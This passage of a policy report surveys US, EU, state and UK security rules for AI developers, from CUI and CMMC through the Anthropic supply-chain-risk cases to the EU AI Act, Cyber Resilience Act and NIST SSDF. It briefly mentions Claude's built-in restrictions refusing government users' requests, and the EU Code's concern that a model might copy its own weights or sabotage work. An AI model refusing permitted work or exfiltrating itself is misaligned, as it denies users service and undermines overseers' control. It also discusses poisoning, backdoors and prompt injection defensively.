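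CUI is sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon. NIST wrote SP 800-171 for private companies that hold CUI. It requires contractors to limit who can log in, ask for a second proof of identity, encrypt CUI, keep logs, control changes to their systems and plan for incidents. These measures would help an AI developer protect a training cluster, but whether the developer has to apply them there depends on the definition of CUI.

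Federal rules define CUI as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that is protected under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The definition excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from an agency nor was created for one. A frontier model trained at the developer's expense on web pages and licensed books therefore falls outside it. The weights might be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than all of a contractor's drawings, but the developer can sell the Pentagon access to the model without applying any SP 800-171 requirements to the training cluster.

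A contractor that fine-tunes a model on controlled unclassified information (CUI) supplied by the department must protect the machines that process it. The definition of CUI was written for documents and doesn't make clear whether the resulting weights also count. Since attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, a cautious contractor would treat the weights and every checkpoint as CUI until the contracting officer says otherwise.

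Contractors struggle to tell what counts as controlled information even when they handle only ordinary documents. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer acknowledged that "inconsistent" marking had caused "operational friction". If officials mark documents such as drawings inconsistently, contractors should not expect them to mark a model checkpoint without being asked.

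SP 800-171 also has a narrower purpose than section 1513, because NIST designed it to keep information confidential. Some of its controls make tampering harder too, but none requires a contractor to check training data for poisoned examples or to test a model for a backdoor. The new framework would have to add those requirements, and it would have to apply based on the model's importance instead of the government's claim to the information.

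### The July 2026 halt

The Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase in July 2026, seven months after Congress named the programme as a foundation for AI security. From 10 November, the second phase would have required contractors handling CUI to obtain Level 2 assessments from outside assessors (Greenberg Traurig, *DoD suspends CMMC deadlines and seeks to reassess requirements*). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the requirements imposed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially on small businesses (announcement carried in Air University's *War Department changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requirements*). SC Media reported an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion (*Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026).

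The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warned contractors not to "stand down", because both the DFARS clause requiring SP 800-171 and the self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 were still enforceable. It expected contracting offices to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and solicitations, but Holland & Knight (2026) wrote two weeks later that the department could still require one, at its discretion, as a condition of award. A bidder should therefore check the solicitation for this requirement.

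A task force had 60 days to review the programme. In the meantime, the department would rely on self-assessments and some government-led checks, with a top-ten list of basic measures as its practical benchmark (McGuireWoods, *DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements, launches 60-day review*, 2026). At a cybersecurity conference in September, Davies said that officials had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform (Harper). Many respondents were companies that would have paid for the assessments. The outside assessors, who would have earned the fees, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Universities wanted flexibility and more help from Pentagon experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). By late October, the task force had outlined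 short- and medium-term steps for the programme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard (Arrington, 2026). Davies's best argument against the old design is that an assessment shows a contractor's security on one day, while attackers and systems keep changing. This applies especially to AI suppliers, which may replace a model several times between assessments. But a self-assessment also shows security on only one day, and no independent assessor carries it out. If the Pentagon builds the AI framework on the interim arrangement, it will repeat the weakness of the civilian attestation form, which depended on the supplier's word.

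### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the same act bans the Pentagon from using or buying models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and from High Flyer, the investment firm that funds it. Published summaries differ on how much further the ban goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Kraus, the section bans outright only DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, and directs the Secretary to consider restricting AI from other companies in adversary nations. A supplier whose base model comes from a different Chinese company needs to check the statute's exact wording and the department's current guidance before it bids. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case, for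 research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism.

Banning models by country of origin addresses some risks better than others. Downloaded weights on an isolated military network cannot send users' queries to a company in China, so the ban adds little protection against that risk there. A backdoor planted during training would still work, and testing cannot rule one out. The ban excludes one group of developers with a plausible motive to plant a backdoor, but it does not stop an intruder from tampering with an American model.

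### Anthropic and the supply-chain-risk powers

Two statutes let the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. The first, section 3252 of title 10, dates from a 2010 effort to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly and gives similar power to the heads of civilian agencies. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic.

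Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats nearly all of them as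 undisputed.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an actual operation. Anthropic answered that once it delivers a model, the weights stay fixed, and it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It said any change requires training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

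Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The government had by then retreated from its claim of backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. That left its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a hearing, and had no power under section 3252 to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

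Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The court refused in April to pause the designation, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the opinion in detail. Under this law the risk can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that good intentions are no defence, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic could pose this risk without a kill switch, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

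The two courts also weighed Claude's past refusals differently. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

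Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and so requires deception. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association, agreed in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), and said the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercion. CCIA represents companies that sell to the government, but the concern follows from the majority's logic, because every developer shapes its models through training and most models refuse some requests.

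On security, the majority was right that a new version can contain behaviour its buyer doesn't want and might not find in testing. The SolarWinds attack showed that a trusted update can carry malicious code, and a model is harder to inspect than SolarWinds's Orion software was. But the risk applies to every supplier of large models, as the government conceded, so excluding one leaves the department exposed to the same risk from its replacement. Contract terms on training records, version control and independent testing would reduce the risk from all of them, and section 1513 could supply such terms.

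Both rulings stand for now because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force until the court rules otherwise.

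### What the example firm owes the Pentagon

The example firm's duties depend first on what it sells. If it sells the Pentagon the same fine-tuned model it sells to everyone else, the purchase may count as commercial off-the-shelf, which CMMC exempts. If the firm adapts the model for the Pentagon and receives only ordinary contract information, it needs a Level 1 self-assessment. SP 800-171 does not apply to the weights or the rented cluster in either case.

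Suppose the department then sends maintenance records marked as CUI and asks the firm to fine-tune the model on them. The 110 requirements apply to the machines that process those records, including the rented ones. The cluster's owner must accept matching terms and meet the Pentagon's standard for cloud services, which is based on FedRAMP. The firm should confirm that the owner will do both before it uploads anything, and should ask in writing whether the new weights and checkpoints are CUI.

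Section 1513 would widen these duties once its terms reach contracts. The firm would have to protect its fine-tuning data, code, weights and evaluation software even if none of them were CUI. Its tier would probably be low, since other systems interest foreign states more than a modest fine-tune of a public model. The firm still couldn't vouch for the original model's training data.

The firm must also check the original model's origin and licence. If the model uses DeepSeek weights, the department could not buy it without a waiver, and the firm should assume that this still applies after fine-tuning. The licence matters because Hegseth's January memo requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Some open-weight licences prohibit particular uses, and a firm bound by one cannot promise its customer those uses. The department would most likely buy from another supplier,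 but under the D.C. Circuit's reading it could also treat a supplier that enforces such a limit as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's exclusion could affect the firm even though its product contains no Claude model, because its engineers may use Claude to write training code. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, lists government lawyers' assurances that contractors could use Claude on work for other customers and, under a general licence, as a tool to write software for a military system. But those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation, which Lin has set aside. The surviving exclusion rests on the 2018 law, so the firm should get a written answer from the contracting officer before using Claude on the Pentagon's version.

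## What European, British and US state law require of AI developers

AI developers that never sell to a government still have security duties under European law and the laws of some US states. The European Union requires adequate protection for the most capable models and sets security conditions for many products that contain AI. California requires large developers to publish how they protect their model weights and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Britain's main text on AI security is a voluntary code.

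### Article 15 and attacks on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places security duties on providers, its term for companies that develop AI and put it on the market under their own name. The act classifies a system as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes remote biometric identification and screening job applicants. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

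*Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. They must also guard against model poisoning, defined as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training".

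Model poisoning matters most to a company like the example firm, which fine-tunes a downloaded model. If the firm sold the result in Europe as a recruitment tool, Article 15 would require it, as the seller, to consider whether somebody had tampered with the original model before the download. Section 1512 of the US defence act also mentions model tampering, but it directs the Pentagon's own policy.

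The article does not specify how much protection is enough, only that measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider using weights it did not train could reasonably argue that nobody can rule out a backdoor in them. Its case would be stronger if it could show where it got the model, why it trusted the source and how it tested for hidden behaviour.

Article 15 treats robustness separately from cybersecurity and defines it as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but engineers use the word more broadly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output from both attacks and accidents. A robustness report may therefore also contain evidence for the cybersecurity requirement, and a compliance team should check which of the reported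 tests involved an attacker.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original act's high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

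The same amendment reworded a rule about suppliers that could help the example firm. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. The example firm therefore appears to be entitled to a written agreement with the developer of an open-weight model. Neither GSA's clause nor section 1513 would give it that right. The amendment also made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

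It is hard to see how this will work for a model that thousands of companies download without contacting its developer. A standard agreement posted beside the weights might satisfy the wording but would help little if it contained no information about the training data.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

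A common rule of thumb puts that number at six times the model's parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens, so the example firm's base model might fall on either side. The firm itself is probably not subject to Article 55, because Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

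Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is the EU's most direct legal duty to protect model weights. Unlike the US rules on CUI, it depends on the model's capabilities, so a frontier developer must protect its weights even if it has no public-sector customers.

The July amendment did not change these dates. *Article 113*, which sets the act's timetable, applies the chapter containing Article 55 from 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines for general-purpose models. That article and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text.

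The threshold may already be a poor guide to which models need this protection. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that the systemic-risk duties would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. In 2025 they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it, consider capability-based tests, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, a provider some distance behind the frontier may have to justify its security to the regulator even though a thief could download a better model for free.

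### Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a fuller explanation of "adequate". The Commission published the final version in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks) covers systemic-risk models. Its Commitment 6 deals with "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft".

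Each company that signs the Code must write a Security Goal stating which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The Code does not name state-backed attackers. A frontier developer could hardly claim in good faith that no foreign intelligence service wants its weights, but each company writes its own goal, and a cautious lawyer might prefer one that is easier to meet.

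An appendix lists security objectives in five groups and attaches at least one measure to each. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also phase measures in as its models become more capable.

Under the Code's general security measures, the company must keep intruders off its network through strong identity checks, multi-factor authentication and a zero-trust architecture. It must also filter suspicious email, control removable drives and install software updates. The zero-trust provision applies to private companies an approach that Executive Order 14028 called for in federal agencies.

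**Protecting unreleased weights.** The company must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, and set alerts for copying to a device it does not manage. It must encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, it must use confidential computing, a hardware method of protecting data while a processor works on it. Only people who need to enter a data centre may do so. (A later section explains how such protections work.)

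**Limiting access through software.** Programs and people need explicit permission to reach the weights, and the company must review those permissions at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools must examine any interface that can reach the weights. A cap on an interface's outgoing data rate slows down a thief who has broken in.

The Code requires companies to check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who might get access to the weights, and to train employees to recognise insider threats. Unusually for a security text, it also treats the model as a possible insider, because a model might copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage work. Companies must therefore run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. They must also check training data for signs of tampering.

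**Testing the defences.** The measures include frequent attack exercises, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. Monitoring software must cover all networks and devices, with a team to respond to its alerts. The company needs regular outside reviews only if it judges its own expertise inadequate.

The register of copies addresses a weakness of a FedRAMP authorisation, which can cover one well-guarded copy of a model and leave others outside its boundary. Commitment 6 applies to the weights wherever they are, until the company publishes or securely deletes them. "Unreleased" therefore seems to refer to the weights, not the product, so a model that customers use only through an online service still needs protection. The commitment should also cover old models and forgotten checkpoints.

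The appendix has much less on tampering than on theft. Only one line, under insider threats, directly addresses poisoned data, although such data can also come from the open web. The appendix has no measures for signing weights, checking that a checkpoint is unchanged before resuming a run, or vetting the software libraries used in training. The monitoring software might detect an intruder on a build server, like the one at SolarWinds, but no listed measure would specifically catch the altered code. Article 15, by contrast, names several kinds of tampering and mentions confidentiality attacks only briefly.

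A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little new capability by stealing a model worse than one available for free. As open-weight models improve, more of a developer's older models become exempt, so the developer can concentrate its security effort on its best ones.

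But the Code does not say how to compare two models. A developer's model might be worse than an open-weight model at mathematics but better at finding software flaws, and someone might want to steal it for that ability. Even a weak model, if stolen, may reveal the developer's training methods or customer data used in fine-tuning. The exemption also does not cover the risk of tampering, though an intruder who can alter a second-rate model can still harm everyone who uses it. For these reasons, a careful developer would keep basic controls on exempt models.

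### What a company gains by signing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says the main benefit is a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the act. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

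Signatories must still submit a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report covers the Security Goal, the measures in place and how those measures meet the goal. Signatories must also explain in it how far the measures match recognised guidance, such as RAND's work on securing weights, and justify any substitute for a listed measure. The reports go to the regulator, so customers and rivals may never see them.

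A company that does not sign the Code has the same duty under Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, which the act does not list. A non-signer such as Meta would probably have to answer the same questions about who might attack, what stops them and how the company knows the defences work. Officials would likely compare its answers with the Code's list, since they have no other official account of what "adequate" means.

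### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Like the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules that apply to AI. The EU adopted it in October 2024 for "products with digital elements", a term that covers most software and hardware able to connect to a device or network. It binds the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product and sells it under their own name.

The scope of the EU Cyber Resilience Act depends largely on where the software runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission issued on 27 July 2026, says that customers must receive the software and run it on their side for the act to apply. The act therefore usually excludes a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it covers the example firm's model and serving software if the firm delivers them for a customer to install.

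A phone app that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers falls somewhere between the two. The app is a product, and the act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The part of the service that answers the app's questions would probably count. The same model could then be covered when people use it through the app but not when they use it through a browser.

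Training clusters probably don't count as remote processing. The Commission excludes a manufacturer's internal systems from that category and gives CI/CD pipelines, the automated tools that build and release software, as an example. A training cluster does similar work for a model. But the manufacturer must still consider security risks while it develops and produces the product, and must document how it checks its production processes. A regulator investigating a poisoned model could ask for those records.

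Open-source software comes under lighter rules if nobody sells it. To qualify, the developer must share the source code openly, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. An open-weight model may fail this test because its licence forbids certain uses, and it is unclear what counts as the "source code" of a set of weights. Software that passes the test can still count as commercial if the developer uses it to make money from other products or services, as a company might when it gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud.

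### Duties for components and vulnerabilities

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the example firm would first have to assess the risks of the product it ships. The product must restrict unauthorised access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and come with secure default settings. The firm must also draw up an SBOM, whereas M-26-05 lets each US agency decide whether to require one. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly.

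The firm must also exercise due diligence over third-party components. The act suggests checking whether a component carries the CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules), whether it gets regular security updates, and whether a public database lists any flaws in it. These checks suit software libraries but work badly for open-weight models. A downloaded model may have no CE mark and may never receive an update, and a vulnerability database cannot list a backdoor that nobody has found. For such a model, the firm is left with the act's other suggestion, which is to run extra security tests.

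After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly and normally provide free security updates. This support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A manufacturer that uses another developer's model might therefore have to repair its product long after that developer had moved on to newer models, and it could not retrain the original itself.

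It is also uncertain what counts as a vulnerability in a model. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities where the risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. Prompt injection seems to fit the definition, since a hostile instruction in a document can make a model leak data. If every known form of it counted, few products built on language models could be sold. It would be more workable to assess the whole product, which could then pass even if its model sometimes followed hostile instructions, provided the surrounding software prevented serious harm. A manufacturer should record that reasoning in its risk assessment.

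Replacing the model in a product can also require a new assessment, because the act treats a changed product as new if the change affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. A security fix normally does not have this effect. A new model that lets a writing assistant run commands on the user's computer probably would, because it adds new ways to attack the product.

Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can already use the Commission's guidance, but it is not binding. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act, no technical standard had yet been officially listed so that manufacturers could rely on it as proof of compliance. Companies preparing in late July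 therefore had to work out for themselves how to meet the requirements.

### How the two EU laws fit together

A product can come under both laws. If the example firm delivers a recruitment tool for customers to install, the tool is both a high-risk AI system and a product with digital elements. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the firm doesn't have to prove the tool's cybersecurity twice. The tool counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements and the firm's formal declaration shows that it provides the level of protection Article 15 requires. The July 2026 amendment repeated this rule in the AI Act, where AI developers are more likely to see it.

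The firm must still account for attacks specific to AI. According to the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for a high-risk system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The firm must also separately meet the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The main rules of the two laws take effect nine days apart for a system like this one, so it makes sense to prepare one assessment for both.

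A provider whose high-risk system runs only on its own servers usually cannot use the shortcut, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover such a system. The provider must then prove compliance with Article 15 directly. A frontier developer that offers models only online may also have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but Article 55 still requires it to protect the weights.

### State laws on frontier developers

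Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. The example firm's revenue is far too low for these duties to apply, as is that of a start-up that trains an enormous model before it has many customers.

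A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework describing how it approaches a list of subjects, including cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Modification" covers tampering, and "internal" parties include the developer's own engineers.

The verb governing this list is "describes", so SB 53 requires developers to publish a security policy but not to reach a particular level of security. A developer that promises to withstand a foreign intelligence service and one that promises only to stop ordinary criminals can both comply. The first takes on more legal risk because it has to keep a more ambitious promise.

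Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, still faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This gives the law more force than a voluntary policy that a company can abandon without notice. However, outsiders may have trouble finding a breach, because developers can redact the published text to protect trade secrets or their own security, and the redacted parts may well be the specific ones.

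New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of unauthorised access, which was closer to a security standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the later text relies mainly on published frameworks. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

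Illinois followed with its AI Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026. A developer that complies in California may not comply in Illinois. It needs to check whether the Illinois provisions require it to describe its security, to follow that description, or to achieve a certain result, because only the last would require a developer with weak protections to improve them.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A developer should treat the state laws as binding unless a federal statute or a court order displaces them.

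### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government has started with a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It justifies a separate code for AI by citing ways in which AI differs from other software, including data poisoning and prompt injection.

The code has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under these principles, developers should track and protect their assets, secure their infrastructure and supply chain, document their data and models, and dispose of both safely. The code covers more of the supply chain than the EU's Commitment 6, and it applies to ordinary AI developers as well as those at the frontier. The example firm could use the code as a checklist even if it never sells in Britain.

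The government also wrote the code as a draft for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body with members from many countries, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and then a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard turns the principles into baseline requirements that an assessor can check. It is voluntary, and a European Standard counts as proof of compliance with an EU law only after the Commission lists it for that purpose.

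UK ministers promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" in the *Government response on cyber security for AI*, but this promise places no duty on anyone until Parliament passes a law. Data protection law already requires developers that handle personal data in Britain to keep it secure, which covers customer records in a training set but not model weights as such.

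### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it protects | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system's behaviour, mainly against tampering and hostile inputs | EU law | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | EU law | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
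| Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | Companies that sign | Unreleased weights, mainly against theft | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | Published July 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware products | The product, its components and its users' data | EU law | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, for the framework | Unreleased weights, at the level the developer sets | State law: publish a policy and follow it | 1 January 2026 |
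| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Frontier models, mainly through a published framework | State law | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers | Depends on the act's wording on security | State law | Signed July 2026; check the act for each duty |
| UK Code of Practice | Nobody; open to any AI developer or operator | AI systems, data and models from design to disposal | Voluntary | Published 31 January 2025 |
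| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | The same subjects as the UK code | Voluntary standard | First specification April 2025 |

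## Applying secure-development standards to model building

Laws such as the EU's AI Act, in Article 55, require adequate security but don't specify how to achieve it. In the United States, the usual reference for methods is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of development practices that was the basis for the old federal attestation form. NIST's 2024 supplement for AI extends the list to training data and model weights. Together the two documents cover most of what a careful developer would do before releasing a model. They help less after someone finds a flaw, because engineers usually can't patch a trained model or rebuild it exactly, as they can with a program.

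### The four groups of practices

The last final version of the SSDF that NIST had issued by spring 2026 was the one by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, from February 2022. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft revision, kept almost all of its tasks and expanded the examples. Both versions sort the practices into four groups:

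- **Prepare the organisation (PO)** covers security requirements, staff roles, tools, and the machines on which developers work.
- **Protect the software (PS)** covers access to code, proof that a release is genuine, and archives of past releases.
- **Produce well-secured software (PW)** covers design, outside components, coding, review and testing.
- **Respond to vulnerabilities (RV)** covers finding flaws after release, dealing with them, and tracing their causes.

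Each task has a code, so PO.5.1 is the first task of the fifth practice in the first group. The SSDF specifies outcomes but lets each organisation choose its methods and define terms such as "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured". Two suppliers can therefore attest to the same practice after doing very different amounts of work, so a buyer who relies on an attestation should ask for the supplier's definitions.

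### The AI profile and the order behind it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". The order defined the latter as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. NIST published the companion, SP 800-218A, in July 2024 as a "profile", a version of the SSDF adapted to one kind of software.

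President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile and, as of October 2026, still planned to draw on it for newer guidance. The revocation changed little for developers, because the profile was always voluntary unless a contract required it.

Booth and colleagues cover sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. They leave out deployment, operation and most data management, except for the security of the data used in development. They cover only cybersecurity, so developers need other guidance on privacy, intellectual property and bias. Their profile gives each task a high, medium or low priority. It must be used with the SSDF because it adds nothing to the SSDF for many tasks.

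### Separate environments and protected weights

Task PO.5.1 is to separate and protect each environment used in development. The SSDF's examples for ordinary software include multi-factor authentication, network segmentation, and minimal direct human access to build servers, the kind of machine where the SolarWinds intruders planted their program. The AI profile adds model training to the list of environments. It recommends limiting access to training pipelines and model registries (the stores that hold a developer's model versions) and monitoring both for changes. The example firm could use separate accounts on its rented cluster for preparing data, fine-tuning and releasing models, so that an attacker who stole the data-preparation password could not use it to replace the finished model.

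Under PS.1.1, developers store code so that only the people and tools that need it can access it. Booth and colleagues extend that task to model weights and add PS.1.3 to protect weights and configuration from theft and tampering. They recommend keeping weights separate from training data, allowing only indirect access to them, and adding measures such as encryption or multi-person approval in proportion to the risk. They also recommend separate storage for reward models, which score a model's answers during training, because an intruder who altered those scores could change what the model learned without directly altering its weights.

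The firm could let its training and serving jobs read the weights while engineers test the model through an interface. Two people would have to approve any export. The profile goes further and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access to weights, though this is one step below a recommendation. Blocking all access would be hard for a small firm, where somebody may have to repair a damaged checkpoint by hand at short notice.

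### Training data and downloaded models

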